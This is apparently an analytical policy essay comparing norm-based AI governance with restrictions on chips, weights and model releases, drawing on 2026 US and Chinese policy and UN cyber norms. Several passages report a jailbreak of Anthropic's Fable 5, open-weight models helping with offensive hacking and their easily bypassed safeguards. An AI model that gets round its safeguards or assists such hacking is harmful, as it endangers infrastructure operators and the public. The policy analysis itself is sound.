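# Governing AI by norms of conduct instead of restricting its development: lessons from cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons

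## What norms of conduct are and how they differ from limits on development

Governments can limit the harm people do with artificial intelligence in two broad ways. They can set rules for how people use and handle the technology, or they can limit who may build or obtain it. Rules about use and handling express norms of conduct, which are shared expectations about how actors should behave. Limits on who can build or obtain a technology are restrictions at the source. For AI, these include export controls on chips, licences for training large models, keeping a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) secret, and pauses in development. People in the AI debate often call such measures "locking down" the technology.

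A case from New Hampshire shows the difference between regulating conduct and restricting development. In January 2024, voters there received phone calls in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice discouraging them from voting in the state's primary. The next month the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law against junk calls. The ruling allowed the FCC to fine companies that use AI voices in their calls and to block the providers that carry those calls, as Fortune (2024) reported. It applies only to the calls, so companies can still make and sell voice-cloning software. To restrict development, legislators could have forbidden anyone to train or release a model that copies voices. Such a ban would have prevented the New Hampshire calls if everyone had obeyed it, but it would also have stopped the use of cloned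 voices in film dubbing and in speech aids for patients who have lost their voices.

Lawmakers can also aim at many points in between. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) reviews possible targets, from chip manufacturers to end users, and finds trade-offs at each. A rule that restricts offensive capabilities may also degrade useful ones, and a policy that spreads AI among more actors may make enforcement harder.

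### The forms a norm can take

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as doctors, soldiers or states. Because the standard has to be shared, a government cannot create a norm by announcing it, as Finnemore (2017) points out in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*. American complaints about hacking for commercial secrets did not establish a norm, and one began to form only when China, the United Kingdom and other G20 countries signed on.

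A norm must also specify who should do what. Finnemore classes the claim that information ought to be free as a principle because it doesn't specify what anyone should do. "AI should be safe" has the same defect, whereas "developers test a new model for hacking ability before they release it" specifies both an actor and an action. Governments often find principles easier to agree on because a vague commitment is hard to hold against them later.

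A norm can exist even when some actors break it. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in what actors feel obliged to justify. In the 1990s, for example, the United States kept explaining why it needed land mines in Korea, which would have been unnecessary without a norm against mines.

Some norms are unwritten. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, an editorial from the summer of 2026, described an "emerging norm" that developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) allow a period for evaluation, then release the model to trusted institutions first. Other norms are political pledges, which are public and written but have no legal force. Six technology companies made such a pledge in September 2026 by signing an AI safety accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord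 on Thursday* (2026), they later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. President Donald Trump called the pledges "morally binding", a phrase that The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* quotes with some scepticism.

A norm can also be a legal duty. The lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, gives the example of a California law, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Finnemore treats law and norms as separate instruments, though she adds that most laws draw on a norm and many aim to create one. Making a norm into law does not guarantee that it will be obeyed. She notes, for example, that Saudi Arabia is a party to the convention against discrimination towards women.

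Lawyers call written commitments without binding force soft law. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen include codes of conduct, standards and guidelines in the term, and observe that states can sometimes use soft law to try out a commitment before putting it into a treaty. Most international rules on AI are soft law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts only one binding instrument, a Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in September 2024. Soft law is attractive partly because it is faster. Many governments consider treaties too slow for a fast-moving technology and worry about locking in the wrong rule. In the United States, a political agreement also does not need Senate ratification.

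### Two separate questions

Norms of conduct can be legally binding, as when the law requires developers to carry out risk assessments. A risk assessment is a documented judgement, made before or during the use of a model, of what harm the model could cause and whether the safeguards suffice. The requirement is a norm of conduct because it governs how the developer proceeds but leaves it free to decide whether to build the model. It would become a restriction at the source if the law also set a pass mark and required developers to stop training a model that failed or keep it off the market.

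Rules that address conduct and rules that address the source can therefore each be voluntary or binding. Recent American practice includes an example of each of the four combinations.

| | Voluntary | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm of conduct** | White House accord (September 2026): six companies promise outside auditors and internal controls | California's frontier AI law (in effect January 2026): large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
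| **Restriction at the source** | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (June 2026) | Commerce Department order (June 2026): Anthropic needs permission before any foreign national may use two of its models |

The order to Anthropic came in a private letter on June 12. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, it covered foreign nationals wherever they were, and the company responded by disabling both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department withdrew this binding restriction on June 30, and promises about conduct took its place. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on standards for future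 releases.

OpenAI's case is harder to classify. The company acted on a request, but Ghaffary and Eastland write of pressure from the administration, and Mint wrote that the government "appeared to compel" the decision. It is also unclear how voluntary other measures are. Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) was describing the administration's framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system. WilmerHale is wary of the word "voluntary" for other reasons. Its *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to check any commitment against what they are telling Congress and regulators, and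 against their duties under state law.

States can also restrict technology at the source without a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate their export controls on arms and sensitive goods, is soft law that relies on transparency and peer pressure. By contrast, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would bind its parties not to develop superintelligence by any means. American legislators are considering binding rules too. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills that would make risk frameworks compulsory, along with proposals to ban superintelligence and restrict chip exports.

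### How norms take hold

Finnemore and Sikkink describe the life of a successful norm in three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. A norm emerges because particular people, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, push for it. Their example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. At this stage norm entrepreneurs rely mainly on persuasion, and they need an organisation to work from.

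If enough states adopt a norm, it reaches a tipping point and then spreads quickly, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade. This rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted it. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. About 60 governments supported it in May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 that supported the treaty that December. During a cascade, states that had felt no pressure at home begin to conform because they want other states to accept and respect them. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop discussing the norm. For example, few now debate whether armies should spare medical staff.

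Many norms never get that far, and whether they do depends on which states back them as well as how many. Some states are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to the mine ban because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. By this measure, a norm of human control over AI is still at an early stage. More than 30 countries have backed a declaration that AI should remain under "human direction, oversight and control", according to *Look to the Skies*, a newsletter of November 2026. A third of the UN's 193 members would be about 65. The Indian Express counted twenty countries and the European Union behind a call for human control that autumn, and noted that neither the United States nor China had signed. They are the two countries that build frontier models. The declaration's wording also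 looks more like a principle than a norm, since it does not specify who must do what.

The theory has limits as a guide to AI. Finnemore and Sikkink call their threshold tentative and concede that nobody can yet predict when a norm will reach it. They drew most of their cases from women's rights and the laws of war. The mine ban prohibits making and keeping mines as well as using them, so its success is only partly a success for rules of conduct. Margarita Petrova, who studied the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, argues that norms can even spread because great powers oppose them. That is harder to imagine for frontier AI, where most of the states that might lead such a movement have no frontier models to give up.

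A state or company may keep to a norm it dislikes, often to protect its reputation. A government that others regard as a rogue loses their trust in later dealings, and Finnemore and Sikkink add that citizens judge their own government partly by its standing abroad. An actor may also hold back out of reciprocity, because it expects its rivals to do the same. A norm also gives other states a basis for sanctions. Once states have written the norm into rules, they can agree on what counts as a breach and respond together, as they did against Iraq after the Gulf War over its biological and chemical weapons.

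Inside organisations, a norm can work without outside threats because training and repetition turn it into habit. Such habits can do harm or good. Economists at the World Bank resisted anti-poverty projects because they could not quantify many of the benefits, and their profession had taught them to distrust such projects. An AI developer whose engineers routinely test for dangerous abilities should need less policing than one whose lawyers have to insist on the tests.

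Reciprocity and sanctions both depend on knowing what others have done. Verification means procedures that let others check that a party is keeping its commitment. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) explains that this is difficult in cyberspace because a state that disclosed the software flaws it planned to exploit would make them worthless. Attribution means establishing who carried out an act with enough confidence to respond. In the New Hampshire case, the FCC could send the cease-and-desist letter mentioned in Cooley's *FCC* (2024) because it knew which company the calls had come from. Where verification is too hard, states can turn to confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information or contact, such as annual declarations or hotlines, that lower suspicion without limiting anyone's capability. *The Nuclear Analogy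 in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers recommend norms and confidence-building measures for military AI where formal verification proves intractable.

### Why cyberspace, outer space and biology

Cyberspace, outer space and biology are the usual comparisons for AI because all three are dual use, meaning that they have both peaceful and harmful uses, and because states have governed them without strong inspection. No international agency inspects cyber arsenals or checks satellites before launch, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Nuclear technology, the other common comparison, has one in the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kavanagh (2019), in *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges*, examined the three fields together with AI because they are dual use and states increasingly compete over them. SIPRI's *International governance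 of artificial intelligence, cyberspace and outer space* (2024) likewise covers all but biology in a single chapter. The resemblance to AI is only partial, because private companies develop most new technology outside the purview of governments, as Kavanagh notes, whereas the early space powers were states. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) rejects a claim that AI, like space in the middle of the twentieth century, is "a blank sheet for global norms", because existing law already applied to both. For example, a 1991 statute on junk calls turned out to cover calls that used a clone of a president's voice.

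## Restricting AI development at its source

Governments can try to restrict AI at its source by controlling AI chips, the weights of finished models, the release of models or training itself. Each depends on a different enforcer, and events in 2026 give some idea of how well these controls work.

### The instruments and who enforces them

Export controls on chips limit who can train and run large models, since both require many specialised chips. The exporting country's government enforces the controls. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this, relying on suppliers to vet their customers. American rules required a licence to send the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in a third country.

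BIS moved to close that gap on 16 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, and it also applies to access by companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which is very few for a frontier developer. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 750 H100s roughly two years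 at 40% of their peak speed.

Much of the enforcement falls on private firms outside the United States. A foreign data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it rents out more than the threshold, and operators that were above it when the rule took effect have 90 days to get one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Operators also have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if they won't pass that information on, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a company might still rent smaller amounts from unconnected sites. Those chips would be of little use for training one large model, which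 needs its chips to work closely together, but they could be enough to run many copies of an existing model.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that the export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it had pressed Congress for a law to extend its authority, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The United States has also loosened some controls. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. Its conditions cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume the seller ships to US customers.

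Securing model weights blocks a different route, theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying for the training, and can try to remove its safeguards. Developers have to provide most of this protection themselves, by hardening their computer systems and watching for insiders who might leak the weights. The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to the weights of advanced models. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then told its officials not to enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

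A licence or government review before release keeps a model from the public until officials approve it. This requires an agency with the skill to test models and the legal power to block their release. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers for this purpose in its June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

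The department acted because it believed someone had found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the warning came from a government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the technique only orally. By Anthropic's account, the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it used a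 transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic complied the same day, and most customers waited nearly three weeks to get the models back. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, though NDTV Profit notes that neither side explained what had changed technically. OpenAI, which had limited the launch of GPT-5.6, said such oversight should not become the long-term default. A government can clearly get a closed model withdrawn within hours, because users reach it only through servers that the developer controls. If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, it is less clear that this withdrawal made anyone safer.

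Officials have no such option with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Limits on open-weight release have to take effect before publication, and the developer's home government has to enforce them. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the effect of such limits depends heavily on China's policy.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. As ChinaTalk reads the draft, a company would need a licence to export a model's weights or unpublished core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage. By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, but four had passed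 two trillion parameters, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower test, covering only large or top-ranked models that were also trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety.

The draft would not ban open release. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry's promise to exempt technology that is already public and to license open-source exports automatically once the company registers them. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). But Beijing would learn from registration which releases were coming, and could use the licence to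 stop one. ChinaTalk points out that the draft also perversely gives companies a reason to rush out their largest models before the rules become final. The ministries took comments until 15 November, but the duty to register exports applied at once.

Caps and pauses restrict training itself. A national cap would need a regulator able to monitor large data centres, and an international one would need a way for rival countries to verify each other's compliance. Campaigners have asked for such limits since at least March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The draft treaty against superintelligence and the American proposals to ban it would go much further. So far, the only pauses have been ones that companies chose themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some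 of their training in 2026 after incidents involving AI agents, but neither decision bound competitors.

### The case for restriction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang make the best-known argument for controlling access. They expect capable AI to give small groups abilities that only great powers used to have, such as engineering a biological weapon or disabling a power grid. A single successful attack of that size could be catastrophic, so a policy that stops most attempts isn't good enough.

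Hendrycks and colleagues propose to handle states and terrorists differently. States can deter one another, and the authors expect that rivals would sabotage the data centres of any government that sought dominance through AI. That threat would not deter terrorists, who have no data centres, and norms have little influence on them because they have no reputation to protect and no interest in reciprocity. The authors therefore propose keeping dangerous capabilities out of terrorists' hands, following the precedents for weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track high-end chips much as they track fissile material and would guard model weights like other sensitive information. AI companies would screen for malicious use, as firms that make DNA to order check requests for the sequences of known pathogens.

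Screening by AI companies is a norm of conduct, so the argument about terrorists weakens the case for norms less than it first seems to. A norm can restrain the companies whose services attackers need, even if it can't restrain the attackers themselves. This protection fails when attackers don't need those companies, for example when they can run an open-weight model on private hardware. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without resistance in a joint evaluation by the British and American government AI testing institutes.

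### The case against

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that determined people will attempt them, but she rejects nonproliferation as the response. She distinguishes between two possible policy targets. A frontier target is whatever the best model can do at the time, and reaching it gets more expensive every year. A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid. That ability may be very expensive for the first developer to achieve, but the cost then falls quickly. She estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

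Misuse by terrorists requires a fixed level of AI capability. To show why this matters, Toner imagines that the uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. She has no such objection to export controls aimed at the frontier. They can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce the number of organisations able to assemble hundreds of thousands. The American rule of November 2026, with its threshold of some 750 chips, is a control of this kind. It would be useless against a terrorist cell but could slow a Chinese company that wants to train a large model.

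Toner proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer instead of indefinite control. The buffer is the period between when a dangerous capability is clearly on its way and when almost anyone can get it, which gives defenders time to prepare. She favours limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, including the common practice of keeping new frontier models closed at first. She warns that the buffer may be too short if several threats arrive within the same few years. She doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, a problem nobody has experience with.

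Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, are more worried about the loss of liberty. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people not responsible for them, and bypasses normal government process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the June order against the company had all three. Officials feared misuse that nobody had demonstrated, burdened the developer and its customers, and issued the order in a private letter.

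The two authors expect such powers to grow. Since the techniques for building AI are widely known and require no scarce material like enriched uranium, a government serious about stopping the spread of a capability would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to closed ones. They recall the 1990s, when the US government treated encryption software as an export-controlled weapon and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. A regime that depends on one chokepoint could also fail all at once if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, and a society that had relied on that regime would have few other defences.

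The Knight First Amendment Institute essay favours investing in resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them, over restricting AI development. Its main evidence comes from software security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted the tools too, and had the advantage of knowing their own systems better. The essay acknowledges that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers taking down major websites before defences caught up. A greater weakness in its case is that resilience needs legislation, money and coordination between many agencies, all of which the essay says the US government handles badly, while issuing an order to one company is much easier. The essay gives reasons to improve how government ordinarily works, but can't show that anyone will do so in time.

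Adam Thierer (2023) had already made an international version of the argument in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He doubted that a global regulator or a worldwide halt could work, because rival governments would have strong reasons to cheat or stay out. He preferred continued communication and cooperation among governments, developers and professional bodies. His objection applies most strongly to treaties that need nearly everyone's consent, and less to chip controls, which the United States can apply alone as long as other countries depend on its technology.

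### How long a lead lasts

Whether restriction can hold can be judged partly by how far open-weight models trail the best closed models. If restriction works, the gap should stay large. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. That gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

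For misuse, hacking ability matters more than general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that leading open-weight models performed on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. These estimates all put the lag at under a year, but they don't establish that it shrank and then grew again, because they use different tests and models.

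The true lag may be somewhat longer, because open models may do especially well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would bring an average lag of four months closer to eight. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model on hacking when the two governments' institutes tested it, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. A shortage of chips is one plausible reason for the remaining gap, since ChinaTalk describes China as short of computing power compared with the United States. The lag figures alone can't show how much of that gap is due to export controls.

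The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open models in AISI's study cost much less to run than the closed models they had caught up with, and that users can easily bypass the open models' safeguards. Toner's argument about fixed capabilities would predict this. The evidence from 2026 therefore counts against any plan to withhold a given capability permanently, but it is consistent with restrictions that delay its spread.

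The lag can also be used to estimate roughly the length of part of Toner's buffer. Suppose a developer in January releases a closed model that can find and exploit flaws in common software far better than its predecessors. On AISI's figures, a model of similar ability would become available for anyone to download between May and August. Defenders may have more time if the developer's tests reveal the ability before release, or if attackers need time to put the open model to use. They have less time if someone steals the weights.

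Four to seven months is enough time for a large software company with early access to search its own code with the new model, repair what it finds and send out updates. In late June 2026, the US government gave a select group of American companies and agencies the kind of head start that defenders need by letting them use Mythos 5 a few days before it lifted the other restrictions. But repairs only help those who install them, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay names schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies as poorly defended. Many of these could not replace old equipment or train staff within half a year. Government procedure is also slow on this timescale, since the 90 days that the November chip rule allows existing operators to obtain a licence would use up most of a four-month buffer.

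The mismatch is worse in biology. In a few months, a government could buy protective equipment and perhaps tighten the screening of DNA orders, but it could not develop a universal flu vaccine or new broad-spectrum antivirals, both of which Toner lists as useful defences. She quotes OpenAI's early 2025 assessment that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. If open models trailed in biology by the six to ten months that AISI measured for hacking, they would have reached the same point by the end of 2025. That date is uncertain, because the lag in biology may be quite different. Even so, work on defences that take years to develop has to begin long before a frontier model makes the threat obvious.

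Toner thinks that in some cases defenders can stay ahead simply by using the newest closed models against attackers who have older ones, but defenders also need time to install patches in hospitals and build vaccine factories. Even an imperfect restriction can therefore be worth having. If chip controls or a delay in open release added three months to a four-month lag, defenders would have seven months instead of four. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

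### Restriction combined with norms of use

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager argue that national standards come under strain when countries are racing one another, because each government fears that strict rules will put it behind. For powerful technologies with military uses, they find a strong historical precedent for only one multilateral approach, which combines non-proliferation with norms of use. Their model is nuclear weapons, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits how many states have the bomb and a norm against using it restrains those that do.

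The two parts support each other. Reciprocity is easier among a few holders who can watch one another than among thousands, and a state has more reason to accept limits on access if those with access accept limits on their conduct. The authors regard non-proliferation as a likely foundation for governing AI but warn that AI could strain such a regime more than nuclear weapons did.

The lag figures show that this strain would come as abilities spread beyond the frontier developers. Few developers work at the frontier, and chip controls can help keep that number small, so norms among them and their governments have a reasonable chance of working. But within a year of a particular hacking ability first appearing, anyone with the right hardware may have it. A norm on its use can still guide governments and companies by then, but protection against everyone else depends on the defences built in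 the meantime.

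## Rules for state conduct in cyberspace

In 2015 governments made two agreements about how states should behave in cyberspace. In June, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms at the United Nations. In September, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets to give companies an advantage. Both agreements leave states free to develop hacking tools for their own use, so they show what norms of conduct achieve when almost nothing restricts the technology. The UN norms cover more kinds of behaviour and have far more supporters, but the narrower promise is more likely to have changed what a government did.

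### The eleven UN norms

The UN has discussed rules for state conduct in cyberspace since 1998, when Russia proposed a treaty on cyber arms control. From 2004, a series of Groups of Governmental Experts took up the work. These small panels met in private and could issue a report only if every member agreed. *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis et al., 2020) reports that members of the early groups talked past one another while Russia pressed for arms control. In 2013 a group agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. The next group met for four separate weeks over the following year and added the norms.

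The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) describes the norms as voluntary and non-binding, and says they are not meant to limit anything international law permits. Some concern cooperation, such as sharing information about software flaws. Others concern conduct states should avoid, such as harming another country's emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with computer break-ins. The two norms that matter most for judging later events concern critical infrastructure and the use of a state's territory.

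Under the norm on critical infrastructure, a state should not carry out or knowingly support an operation that "intentionally damages" such infrastructure or "otherwise impairs" the services it provides to the public. The norm covers only operations that also breach the state's obligations under international law, so it adds little for a government that already considers such attacks illegal. It also doesn't cover access alone, so a foreign intelligence service that copies files from a power company's network hasn't broken it if the power supply is unaffected. Each state decides which infrastructure is critical. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), which explains how to read each norm, gives health care, energy, water, finance and elections as examples.

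States also should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. Suppose hackers working for one government use rented servers in a second country to shut down hospitals in a third. Under the 2021 guidance, the third country should notify the second, which should acknowledge the message and take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to stop the attack. The second country isn't expected to monitor everything on its networks, and it isn't responsible for the attack merely because it came through servers there. The United Nations report of 2015 had already cautioned that an operation's origin in a country may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. This is reasonable, since hackers routinely use other people's machines, but it also makes it easier for a government that shelters hackers to deny responsibility.

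Experts from twenty countries can't commit the rest of the world, so the list went to the General Assembly. On 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers cut the power in parts of Ukraine, the Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution calling on all members to be guided by the experts' report.

### From a failed round to a permanent forum

The next group of experts, from 25 countries, ended in 2017 without producing a report. Ruhl and colleagues point to its larger size and to worsening relations between the great powers, but the reported disagreements were mostly about how the victim of an attack may respond. Members could not agree on how the laws of war and the right of self-defence applied, or on countermeasures, which are steps that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take against another state that has broken the law first. Cuba and Russia were especially opposed to letting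 states answer a cyberattack by non-cyber means. The group therefore failed largely over enforcement, even though the United States, China and Russia had all accepted the norms two years earlier.

The United States then sponsored another group of experts, while Russia sponsored a working group open to every UN member. The rival groups both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the existing framework instead of producing competing rules. The experts kept the eleven norms and explained each in more detail, with examples of how governments could follow it.

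A second open working group ended in July 2025 by agreeing to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. The General Assembly endorsed the plan in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that the Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with yearly plenary meetings and a review conference in the fifth year. It decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. States can use it to discuss threats, norms and assistance, but it has no power to investigate an attack or rule that a state has broken a norm.

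The Mechanism has spent much of its first year on procedure. In March 2026 members elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, as chair (Digital Watch, *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, 2026). They could not agree on an agenda or on who should lead the two smaller groups that would do the detailed work (Digital Watch, *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*).

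They adopted the agenda and began discussing threats at the first full meeting in July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists ransomware, AI and threats to undersea cables among their main concerns. France, Japan, Brazil and other countries warned that AI could speed up attacks, find software flaws automatically or help less capable attackers. Members also wanted to avoid duplicating the UN's separate talks on AI, which López also co-chairs. The two smaller groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December.

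The old dispute over binding rules continues in the new body. *Всемирный механизм в действии*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Russia and several other countries want any new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states want them to be voluntary. Governments also disagree about who may attend. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) found that governments had blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. A single objection is enough to block an applicant, and Russia alone objected to 43 of them. Kommersant adds that European countries rejected some of the Russian applicants. Many of the excluded organisations run networks or respond to attacks, so the Mechanism has lost some of the people best placed to tell it how states behave.

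### How states have behaved

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and disconnected about 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, until engineers restored it by hand. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, but Western governments took years to do so formally. Britain blamed Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, in February 2020. The European Union imposed sanctions on the GRU unit responsible that July, and US prosecutors charged six of its officers in October. Russia denied involvement.

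The blackout was almost exactly what the infrastructure norm forbids. Russia had been fighting in Ukraine since 2014, which may explain why a norm intended for peacetime did so little to restrain it. Hackers hit the Ukrainian grid again in December 2016, before any Western government had formally blamed Russia for the first attack, so Russia had seen little sign by then that breaking the norm would have consequences.

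NotPetya did much more damage. In June 2017 the GRU hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through the networks of international companies. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. Ruhl and colleagues cite a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage.

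Governments were faster to attribute NotPetya. Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military in February 2018, less than eight months after the attack, and the US Treasury announced sanctions in March. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences". It did not mention the UN norms in its statement, although the attack had disrupted Ukrainian banks and transport.

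Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group that has broken into American infrastructure but is not publicly known to have damaged any. Microsoft, the United States and four allied governments exposed the group in May 2023. Microsoft traced its activity to mid-2021, but US agencies reported in February 2024 that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. If so, attribution came more than four years after the first break-ins. The group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war.

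The FBI obtained a court order and removed the group's malware from hundreds of American routers, and US agencies published advice on how to find the hackers. China publicly denied any part in the campaign. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged it at a private meeting with American officials, who took this as a warning about US support for Taiwan.

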